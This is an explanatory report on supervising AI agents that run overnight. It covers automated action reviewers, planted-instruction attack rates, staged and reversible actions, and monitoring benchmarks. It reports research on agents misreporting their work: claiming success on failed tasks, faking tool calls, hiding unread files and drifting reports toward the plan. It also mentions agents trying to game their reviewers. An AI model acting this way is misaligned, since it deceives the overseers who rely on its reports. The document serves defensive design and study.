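When nobody is at the screen, a scheduled run on Anthropic's servers stops at this threshold, while a run started from a script skips the refused action and continues. Anthropic originally ended script runs at the threshold.

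If wrong blocks were independent and happened at the 0.4% rate, any given three calls would all be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million times. Several blocks in a row therefore nearly always have a common cause. According to Anthropic, the cause is usually that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. The threshold also exists to catch an agent that keeps trying to do something its user wouldn't want. Further attempts don't help in either case, so the shop could withdraw the refund tool for the rest of the night, let the agent go on drafting replies, and report the blocks in the digest.

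### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex leaves most actions unreviewed. Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands without network access. A separate agent reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, judging each by the user's intent, the context, the security policy and the likely effect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

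This approach assumes that an agent can do little serious damage inside the sandbox. That is often true for a programmer, whose folder usually has a version history. The shop's mailbox and payment system are outside any such folder, so nearly every action that matters would need review, and a sandbox would save the shop's reviewer much less work than it saves a programmer.

The two products also respond differently to repeated refusals. Codex stops the run automatically, to discourage the agent from trying to game its reviewer. In artificial test cases where agents exceeded their instructions, Auto-review refused about 90% of the actions it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security.

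Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which planted hostile instructions in the material that agents read. None of the attempts succeeded against current Claude models with the automated reviewer on, and 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The gap is due more to the underlying models than to the reviewers, since the rates without a reviewer were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's sandbox and reviewer together stopped over two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

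Some of Anthropic's customers add fixed rules to the reviewer. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, deny the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set the reviewer never to approve messages to other people. One Nuro engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and in the morning found three pull requests, which a person could still reject. Anthropic chose and published these accounts, so they describe how satisfied customers work and can't be used to estimate how often things go wrong.

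### Staged actions

A pull request is a well-developed form of staging because the proposed change and the live code are separate from the start. In GitHub's agentic workflows, the agent can read the repository while it runs but can only write its proposed changes to a buffer. After the agent exits, other software checks whether the workflow's author allowed this type of change and whether the agent stayed within the limit, such as three pull requests per run. The software also removes secrets and unwanted content such as links. A separate job with its own permissions then makes the remaining changes.

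According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the pull requests arrive as drafts by default, at most one per run. The author can raise that limit and set the pull requests to close automatically after some days. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a rehearsal in which the agent does all its work but the software only shows what it would have created. The shop could rehearse for a week by having the payment tool list refunds without paying them. The owner could then compare the list with their own decisions before letting the agent pay any refunds.

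A delayed outbox is a weaker form of staging, in which each message is sent at a set time unless somebody removes it first. The delay has to last past the night. If the outbox holds replies until 11:00, the owner has three and a half hours to check them after the digest arrives. This suits a reply such as "your parcel left on Monday", where a mistake does little harm. During the holiday in the mountains, however, messages would go out unchecked. To prevent this, the shop could make the outbox release messages only on days when the owner has opened the digest.

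When the owner approves a staged action, the approval should cover exactly what they read. In the UT Austin slides, the software records the action's content, recipients, timing and conditions, and computes a short fingerprint of that record. The approval is valid only for that fingerprint, works once and expires after a set time (15 minutes in the slides' example). If any of these details change before the action runs, the software rejects the approval and the agent has to prepare a new request. If the shop's owner approves "refund 120 euros for this order to this customer", the agent can't use that approval to refund 130 euros or to refund someone else.

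### A fleet that leaves merging to its owner

In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, software developer Dan Holloran (2026) describes a small Mac that starts a Claude Code session five times a day, beginning at 01:05, to work in stages on eight of his code repositories. The first agent lists tasks in a fixed order of priority, with broken main versions at the top and ideas for improvements at the bottom. It hands each task to another agent, which works in a fresh copy of the code.

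Before that agent can open a pull request, it has to run the repository's checks and send its changes, without the reasoning behind them, to a separate reviewing model. It fixes the problems the reviewer finds and repeats the process until the reviewer finds no more. Holloran's reason for this setup is that a model reviewing its own work in the same context mostly agrees with itself. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer, but that reviewer judges actions before they happen rather than finished work.

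The agents push their work from a separate account that can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. Holloran gets a review request only when every automated check has passed. If a decision belongs to him, the first agent writes it into a file of numbered questions and continues with other work, much as the shop's agent does with the 120-euro refund. Each pull request also lists the checks, the review rounds and the findings that the agent chose to skip. He reads the skipped findings first.

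One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 within a few hours. This shows how many proposals one person can handle when they arrive already tested, but not whether the 33 were good, because the post doesn't count later faults and a few hours for 36 proposals leaves only minutes for each. Holloran is also an experienced developer writing about his own system. He has announced further posts on what went wrong, including access tokens that leaked into transcripts. Keeping merges for himself did not prevent those leaks, because they happened during the runs.

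### Actions that someone can undo

With staging, the owner decides before an action takes effect. The alternative is to let the agent act and rely on reversing its mistakes. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this alternative in *GoEX*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of a model's action than the proposed code or command, so a person could check afterwards if the system offered two protections. The first is a way to undo actions where possible. The second, for actions that can't be undone, is "damage confinement", which means limiting the worst case in advance, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them.

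The system looked up each action's reverse in a table. If there was no entry, it asked the model to propose one and recorded whether the reversal worked, so that the model would be wrong at most once. Developers who needed firmer guarantees could fill in the table themselves. For databases, the system could also hold a change open until the user committed it or rolled it back.

Long tasks made of several steps had posed a similar problem for databases for decades. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, traces the usual solution, the saga, to Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. A saga pairs each step with a compensating transaction, an operation that counteracts it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if the shop's agent reserves a replacement mug, creates a delivery label and then fails to update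 the order, the software cancels the label and then releases the mug.

A compensation can also fail, because it is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). For example, the courier may refuse to cancel a label after collection. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a model asked to find the right compensation during a failure may invent a wrong one, which is a good reason to write down each action's compensation beforehand. Of the 435 works examined in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 had any mechanism for rolling back.

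Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a complete undo: the earlier state was recorded in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The shop's refund fails the second condition, because only the customer can send the money back, and a sent email fails the third.

Restoring a file perfectly can still erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had software restore files after an agent's edit. In all eight trials where somebody else had edited the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the later work in all eight. In four of them, both edits touched the same line, and the method left the agent's edit in place for a person to sort out. If the shop's owner restored last night's copy of the order list at breakfast,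 every order placed since then would be lost.

### Sorting the shop's actions

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. An agent may freely take actions that have no effects, and may take fully restorable ones if it notifies the owner afterwards. If a known further step can repair an action's effects at a limited cost, the agent must either ask first or have a budget approved in advance. It must ask each time before taking an action that is hard to recover from, and should never take an irreversible one on its own authority.

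These classes alone remove few prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recorded agent runs, with no approved budget. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. A budget or a staging area lets the rest continue overnight.

Reversibility also doesn't account for the size of the harm, which the UT Austin slides include in their tiers. A wrong delivery date in an email is as irreversible as a leaked address, but far less serious. The table sorts the shop's actions by both reversibility and size of harm.

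| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages, look up orders | Nothing to undo | None, as long as the data stays in the shop | Run freely |
| Save a draft reply | Yes, by deleting it | A minute of the owner's time | Run freely |
| Take a lamp off sale | Yes, by listing it again | A few lost orders | Run within a cap of one or two products a night |
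| Refund up to 50 euros | Only if the customer agrees | At most the nightly cap | Run within a cap |
| Refund more than 50 euros | Only if the customer agrees | The price of the order | Stage for review |
| Send a reply | No, though a correction can follow | A false promise, or private data sent to a stranger | Stage for review |
| Delete messages or order records | Only from a backup | Lost evidence in a dispute | Never run unattended |
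| Change the refund limits or the agent's own permissions | Yes, but not what happened in between | No upper limit | Never run unattended |

The agent has no tool for actions that must never run unattended. The action in the last row is one of these, even though the owner could reverse the setting in seconds, because every other row depends on those limits.

The owner should choose the stricter rule when in doubt. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 real tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance. He agreed with the draft on 75 of 148 tools and put 67 in a stricter class. This shows that people who know the scheme well can disagree about what counts as undoable, though one co-author's review doesn't establish which labels were right.

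### Whether a review in the morning comes too late

By 07:30, a refund issued overnight is five hours old, and the customer may have spent it. Someone could fairly object that reading about it then isn't supervision. Patil and colleagues partly conceded this when they wrote that tasting a cake is probably better than checking its recipe, but that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

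The objection is correct for irreversible actions. Once a customer's address has been emailed to a stranger, the owner cannot take it back, however promptly they read the digest. This is why, under the limits in the table, the agent saves replies as drafts and cannot delete anything. The objection is weak for a draft or a delisted lamp, as long as the owner checks before anyone acts on the mistake.

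Small refunds lie in between. The owner will read about them too late to stop them, and the cap is the most the owner has agreed to lose by letting them through. An owner who would be upset to lose 200 euros in a night should set a lower cap or stage all refunds. Losses can also add up over several nights when nobody reads the digests.

### What staging costs

Every staged action waits for the owner. On an ordinary night, 12 customers get their answers after breakfast instead of at 02:10, and few will mind. But if the owner spends two weeks in the mountains and nobody sends the drafts, 12 a night add up to 168. By the time the owner returns, many customers will have written again or asked their bank for the money. Reading the drafts at a minute each would take nearly three hours, and the owner is likely to start approving them unread.

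GitHub's limits keep such a queue short. GitHub has set one of its own workflows, which tidies code, to open only drafts, let them expire after two days, and propose nothing when nothing needs changing. Expiry works well for code because the agent can propose the same tidy-up again next week, but an expired reply to a customer leaves them without an answer.

The shop has to shorten its queue in other ways. When the owner is at home, it could move the most routine replies to the delayed outbox. For the holiday, the owner could write a fixed acknowledgement that the software sends once to each customer, with a date by which a person will reply. Someone else could release the drafts every few days. If nobody can, the owner might pause the agent's refunds too, since nobody would read the digest that lists them.

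## Whether the agent's own report can be trusted

The shop's 07:30 digest lists 12 drafts, three refunds and a complaint about a lamp, and the owner uses it to decide what to send and what to look into. How much the owner can trust each line depends on where it came from.

### Three sources of evidence about a run

The owner can learn about the 35-euro refund from the agent's self-report, the run record, or the shop's account with the payment provider. The account shows the state of the world after the run, in this case whether the money has gone out.

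Only the self-report contains an explanation of the agent's actions, for instance that it took "arrived in two pieces" as a request for a refund. The agent can also use the report to point out doubts, such as when two orders both fit the customer's description. But the report may leave out a refund the agent issued or include one it didn't.

The run record shows both of those errors, and it also shows whether the agent refunded a different order from the one the customer wrote about. It can't show that the money arrived, because a payment provider may accept a request at 02:10 and fail it at 05:00 when the customer's bank rejects the transfer. A log can also make the work look more successful than it was. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that ran four checks on its connection to an outside service and reported that they had passed.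 The checks had used stored responses, and the software had made no live request.

The payment provider's records show whether the shop paid the refund, but not why, or whether the agent looked up the order first. An agent can get the right result without following the right procedure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues on a customer-service benchmark, where 27% to 78% of the runs graded as successes broke at least one procedural rule.

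The run record is good evidence only if the agent can't alter it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The shop's software should therefore keep the record somewhere the agent has no permission to write.

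### Why a report can leave out most of a run

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of a run the agent's self-report covers. It used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 recorded sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which programmers worked with agents on their own projects. A model split each final report into separate claims, and fixed rules or the model then matched the claims to actions in the log. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

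The reports account for few of the agent's actions mostly because they are short and the method matched each claim to at most one action, rather than because of concealment. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so such a report could cover at most 7% of the actions.

The shop's digest would score little better. Tuesday's digest would make seven claims if it gave the number of messages and drafts, named each refund, and mentioned the 120-euro decision and the lamp. It would leave out at least 33 of that night's 40 tool calls, including the ten order lookups, which the owner doesn't need to read about.

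The share of the log that a report omits is also a weak indicator of whether the work was good. In sessions where the programmer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log. The measure counts every action equally, so an unmentioned file search weighs as much as an unmentioned deletion. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions, about one in 310, matched a pattern for irreversible commands. A useful test of a summary would be whether it includes those.

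Still, a report isn't enough to reconstruct a run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. The model's lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match with the log.

They also compared reports with the plans that agents had stated earlier. Agents never carried out about 28% of their planned steps. When an agent kept to its plan, the sequence of actions implied by its report resembled the log. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. This result covers the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, and it concerns the order of broad types of action, not whether each sentence was true. It matters for unattended work because the agent's plan will usually follow the owner's instruction, so a report that drifts towards the plan describes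 what the owner wanted to happen.

### When a report misleads

A report can harmlessly leave out an order lookup, but if it leaves out that four customers got no reply, the owner will assume that the agent dealt with everyone. Smyth and colleagues tested for this kind of omission and for outright false claims. They gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as checking the security of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each task involved 100 to 519 files, which together fit within the model's input limit. Most models did each task 20 times, for 1,140 runs in total.

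The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. A separate model then compared each final report with the list of files read. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see the consequences of leaving them unread.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
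|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unread and reported a complete review | 409 | 58% |

In 80.4% of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent's report misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning that the work was incomplete. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so an honest report doesn't mean the work was thorough. But their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

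Agents completed more reviews when they used helper agents, but they were no more honest about the gaps that remained. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited handing parts of the work to helpers. With helpers, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Misleading reports still fell from about 46% to 31% of all runs, because fewer runs had a gap to report.

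These rates come from tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to require thorough reading, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent with 13 emails has much less reason to skip one than an agent with 519 documents. The test also did not require any intention to deceive. One explanation, which the researchers offer but did not test, is that training rewards work that looks complete, since a grader who reads only the final message can't tell a finished task from a convincing description of one.

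In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from ordinary use, drawn from SWE-chat. They checked the claims in each report against the earlier conversation and tool calls. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 100 of those reports contained two or more such claims.

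A separate analysis of error types covered 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. A claim could be counted under more than one type.

Overstated success made up 69%. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. A similar error in the shop would be an agent reporting "all refunds handled" when one had failed.

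Another 13% misreported something the agent had observed. One agent that created four new task files reported that pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, when the folder held 10. In 12% the agent gave a faulty explanation, often a guess about a cause presented as fact. At the shop, an agent might report that "the courier lost the parcel" when it had seen only that the tracking page hadn't changed since Friday.

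In the last 8%, agents cited real evidence about the wrong thing. One agent reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version. Similarly, the shop's agent could find a refund on a customer's earlier order and report that the new refund had been paid.

In many of these cases the agent had done real work, and the tests or checks it mentioned had passed. Such errors are hard to spot because the parts the reader happens to check are true. The proportions may not hold for all errors, since the cases include only those that a user noticed and the agent conceded.

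### How far the findings carry over to a support mailbox

The evidence is narrower than four studies might suggest, because three of them used the same collection of programming sessions, SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues used it, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and Sun and colleagues used it for part of their test. Claude Code accounts for 83% of its sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also looked for material outside programming and found two candidate collections, but one recorded screen taps without any text by the agent, and they did not get to the other in time.

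Advani studied the setting most like the shop's. He examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by models from eight families, on tasks such as changing flights, returning goods and fixing phone problems. After each conversation, a program compared the final state of the database with what it should have been. An agent might report processing a $686 refund when the database contained no such refund.

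The agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail conversations. Because most conversations succeeded, these false claims occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. Closing messages were classified as claims of success or admissions of failure using fixed word patterns, and a human check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

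Agents claimed success in only 3% of their failures on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This fits the idea that an independent check discourages or exposes false claims, but the telecom tasks differ from the rest in other ways, and Advani cautions that establishing the cause would take more such settings. A real customer can also notice that a refund hasn't arrived, though perhaps only after a week.

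False reports of success therefore occur in customer service, and the shop should expect some. None of the studies gives a rate for an agent that handles 13 emails and makes small refunds. The shop's owner can check the agent's reports by looking up whether a draft exists or a refund went out, whereas in a software project it can be hard to establish that a program works under all conditions.

### Building the digest from the record

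The owner can avoid most of these errors by having a short program, with no language model in it, assemble the factual part of the digest after the run.

The program starts with the run record. It lists the messages that arrived, those the agent opened, the drafts the agent saved and the refunds the agent requested, each with its message or order number. It counts only calls that returned a success and lists failed and refused calls separately, so a refusal at the 50-euro limit appears in the digest even if the agent never mentions it.

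Shortly before 07:30, the program compares this list with the outside systems. It looks for each draft in the drafts folder and uses a read-only key to check the status of each refund with the payment provider. A refund that failed at 05:00 now appears as failed, and one that is still on its way appears as pending rather than paid.

If the mail server doesn't respond, the program has to write "could not check". Otherwise a broken connection could look like a night with no drafts.

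The agent then writes only the explanation, which covers why it treated a message as a refund request, what it was unsure about, and what the owner has to decide. The program gives the agent the finished list and inserts the names and amounts itself, so the agent can't report four refunds when there were three. The model is most useful for writing explanations because the run record doesn't include reasons.

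Finally, the program marks each line as checked or unchecked. A checked line should name the system that confirmed it and the time, as in "paid, according to the payment provider at 07:25". Everything in the agent's own words stays unchecked. Yang and colleagues suggest similar wording for programming agents, where each claim states the version it concerns, the test conditions, the record behind it, and what nobody has verified yet. For an agent that had tested a plug-in only against a stand-in for the real program, they propose reporting the test result and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". This still credits the agent's work, whereas a report that hedged everything would avoid false claims but be useless to the reader.

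A "checked" mark has a limited meaning. For example, it can confirm that 35 euros went to a particular customer, but not that the customer deserved the money. Whether the owner heeds the marks depends on the digest's design.

### "I answered all 31 messages"

After a weekend sale, the shop's mailbox receives 31 messages in one night. In the morning the agent reports, "I answered all 31 messages," but the run record shows 27 saved drafts.

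The sentence contains two errors. The agent has answered nobody, since the drafts are waiting for the owner to send them, and "all" is wrong by at least four messages. The sentence does match the owner's instruction to answer every message, as one would expect if reports drift towards describing the plan.

To find the missing four, the program takes the message numbers from the mailbox and removes every number that has a draft:

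31 messages received − 27 messages with a draft = 4 messages without one

A check of the agent's report has to match individual messages by number, not just compare totals. If an agent says it drafted a reply to each of 31 customers, finding 31 drafts doesn't prove the claim, because the agent could have written two drafts to one customer and none to another.

The run record shows that the agent opened only two of the four messages. One was an advertisement. The other was from a customer who threatened to go to a lawyer, and the agent left it for the owner, as instructed. Leaving out the advertisement is ordinary summarising, but the false sentence also hid the customer's threat and the two unopened messages, which nobody has dealt with.

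The agent could also have misled the owner without writing anything false. "I drafted 27 replies" is true, but a reader who doesn't know how many messages came in would assume the work was finished. In Smyth and colleagues' terms, this is an omission, the original sentence is an overclaim, and "I drafted 27 replies and did not get to two messages" is an admission. The program always produces the admission, because it does the subtraction whether or not the agent mentions a gap.

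| Line in the digest | Where it comes from | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 31 messages received | Mail server | Checked |
| 27 drafts saved, none sent | Run record, compared with the drafts and sent folders | Checked |
| 2 messages never opened, with links | Mail server, compared with the run record | Checked |
| 2 messages opened but left without a draft, with links | Run record, compared with the drafts folder | Checked |
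| "One is an advertisement. The other mentions a lawyer, so I left it for you." | The agent | Unchecked |

The owner can check the last line by opening two emails. If the digest had contained only the original sentence, the owner would have had to doubt it first and then go through 31 emails to check it.

The record also doesn't show whether the agent understood the 29 messages, only that it opened them. Smyth and colleagues found that the agent failed to report a planted defect about 17% of the time even when the model had received every line needed to recognise it. Some agents reviewing a mathematical proof restated its faulty step in corrected form and then certified the proof. The shop's agent could similarly read "please don't refund me, just send a new mug", mistake it for the usual complaint, and issue a refund that passes every check.

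### What a second model can check

Comparing the customer's message with the refund takes judgement, so a short program can't do it. The owner could have a second model read the record and look for mistakes, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported an agent's claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human reader accepted 36%. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human rejected, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts about which claims were false.

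Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false claim of success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge got above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success, but removing those messages did not solve the problem. A simple statistical program based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but it was trained on thousands of conversations with known outcomes, which a small shop doesn't have.

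Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It breaks a report into claims, looks for the kinds of error they had catalogued, and cites evidence for each verdict. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

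The gap between the last two studies probably has several causes. FaithDetector uses a newer model than any of Advani's judges, and it examines one claim at a time instead of the whole task. It also had an easier standard to meet, because the correct answers used to score it came from people who read the same kind of records it did, while Advani compared his judges' verdicts with the database. A checker that reads only the record can't know that a bank rejected a transfer at 05:00.

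Checking the agent's claims also misses choices that the agent never mentions. Suppose the shop's agent decides to refund late deliveries as it does broken goods. Every refund in the digest is real and every amount is correct, but the owner never learns that the agent has adopted a new policy.

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether a monitoring model can find such choices. In one part, they deleted rules from a project's documentation, and the monitor had to identify the behaviour in the code that the documents no longer covered. In another, they changed five behaviours in a program in ways that its existing tests did not catch. The third part uses 100 real SWE-chat sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to name the decision the user most needed to confirm and point to the evidence.

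With the plain session history, eight models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. A tool that arranged the history into a graph of requests, actions and responses raised this to between 37% and 61%. When the researchers examined the failures of three models that used the tool, they found that the monitor had been shown the relevant events every time but had not recognised their importance.

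Those 100 sessions all contained a choice worth raising, but in a further test only half of 100 sessions did. With the plain history, GPT-5.6 Luna warned in 90% of the sessions with such a choice and 88% of those without, which is barely better than warning every time. GLM-5.3 with the graph tool was more selective, warning in 54% and 16% respectively.

Even at those rates, most of the warnings the shop received would be false. If five nights in 100 involved a choice that the owner ought to know about, the monitor would catch about three of them and raise about 15 false warnings on the other 95 nights. The five nights are assumed, and the rates come from programming sessions. The benchmark also counts a choice as important only if a user objected to it, so it leaves out choices that users never noticed.

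The shop can still use a second model for narrow questions. For each refund, the software could give it the customer's message and the order, and ask whether the customer requested a refund and which sentence shows it. If the model quotes no sentence, or quotes one that isn't in the message, the digest lists that refund for the owner to check. If the model finds nothing wrong, the digest should still label that as a model's opinion, because Advani's judges also found nothing wrong with many refunds that never happened.

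The program can reveal policies the agent didn't mention by grouping refunds by the reason the agent gave for each. If the owner has only ever allowed refunds for broken goods, a line like "late delivery: 4 refunds, 96 euros" is enough to show that the agent may be following a policy the owner never set.

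## Designing a digest that people read and can check

The shop's owner has a few minutes to read the digest at 07:30. It has to be easy to read, so that the owner finds what needs doing, and easy to check, so that the owner notices errors. These are separate aims. In several experiments, a better display of an agent's work made people faster and more confident but not clearly more accurate.

Most evidence from working digests is about whether people read them. *The Daily Dose* (Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that radiation oncology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, receive every morning. A program starts at 05:00, and a language model summarises the medical record of each patient on that day's schedule. One month after launch, 55 of 110 recipients answered a survey, and 29 of them said they read the email daily. People who ignore an email probably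 also ignore surveys about it. The share of all recipients who read it daily was 26% if none of the 55 non-respondents did.

Some respondents complained that summaries were incorrect or left out critical information. A survey can't show how many such errors readers missed. To find out, researchers have to give people an agent's work with known errors in it.

### Three studies at Microsoft Research

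*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and the researchers used its results to design the next.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could inspect a log of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In a pizza order, the log recorded three added items when the cart held two, and the participant believed the log. Most participants found the log too long and repetitive.

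The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum membership wanted no guest passes. For each design, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

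| Summary design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on all answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The designs were tested on different tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A sentence such as "I looked up each order before refunding" could reassure the shop's owner in the same way, even if the agent had looked up the wrong order. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors.

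For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full log, so that clicking on a requirement or assumption led to the relevant passage and screenshot. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong.

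Participants gave the right verdict 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole improvement came from rejecting fewer right answers.

The new display seemed to save time. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with it and 271 without it. But participants who missed an error were more confident in their verdict with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

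### What samples of 12 can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the measurements (the pooled standard deviation). It then applies a correction, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For the time taken to catch an error, the calculation is

g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

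The spread was 61.7 seconds and the correction is 0.97. The minus sign means the new display was faster. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of the new display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to catch an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy of all verdicts | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

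The intervals are wide. Given the accuracy result, the display could make people moderately worse at judging answers or much better. The study therefore found no clear gain in accuracy, but it doesn't rule one out. Even the time saving might be zero. The first and last intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats verdicts as independent although some came from the same person.

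Samples this small show how people go wrong more reliably than how often they do. The green ticks are a likely cause of the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. The shop's program avoids that error by taking its marks from outside systems.

### Opening the evidence instead of reading about it

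Another approach is to take the reader to the material the agent used. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool for checking a web agent's answer after the agent has finished. A program converts the agent's log into a uniform list of steps. A language model then picks out the web pages the answer relied on and the relevant passages. Finally, the tool reopens those pages live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the passages highlighted.

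In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The reopened page shows that the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user can correct the location on the page and keep the agent's student filter and price sorting.

The tool leaves out most of the log. In 96 recorded runs, the agent took about 12 steps on average, and only three of them mattered for checking the answer. About 80% of the pages the model selected were relevant, but it missed 14% of the pages it should have selected. A reader who sees only the selection may not notice that pages are missing.

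Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people from a research university. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and submitted a corrected answer where needed. Participants used HANSEL for half of the tasks and had the agent's answer, source links and the log for the other half.

When participants reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, and reported less effort with the tool. They were right 82% of the time with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the tasks where the agent had been wrong, they reached the right answer 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 times without it. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Some had checked only that the agent took the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct. People may check less in daily life, because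 in the study a researcher was present and had asked for correct answers.

Faster checking is still useful, because an owner who needs two minutes per refund instead of three can check more refunds. But feeling well informed doesn't prove that the digest works.

Misplaced confidence was also common in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people supervised a programming agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

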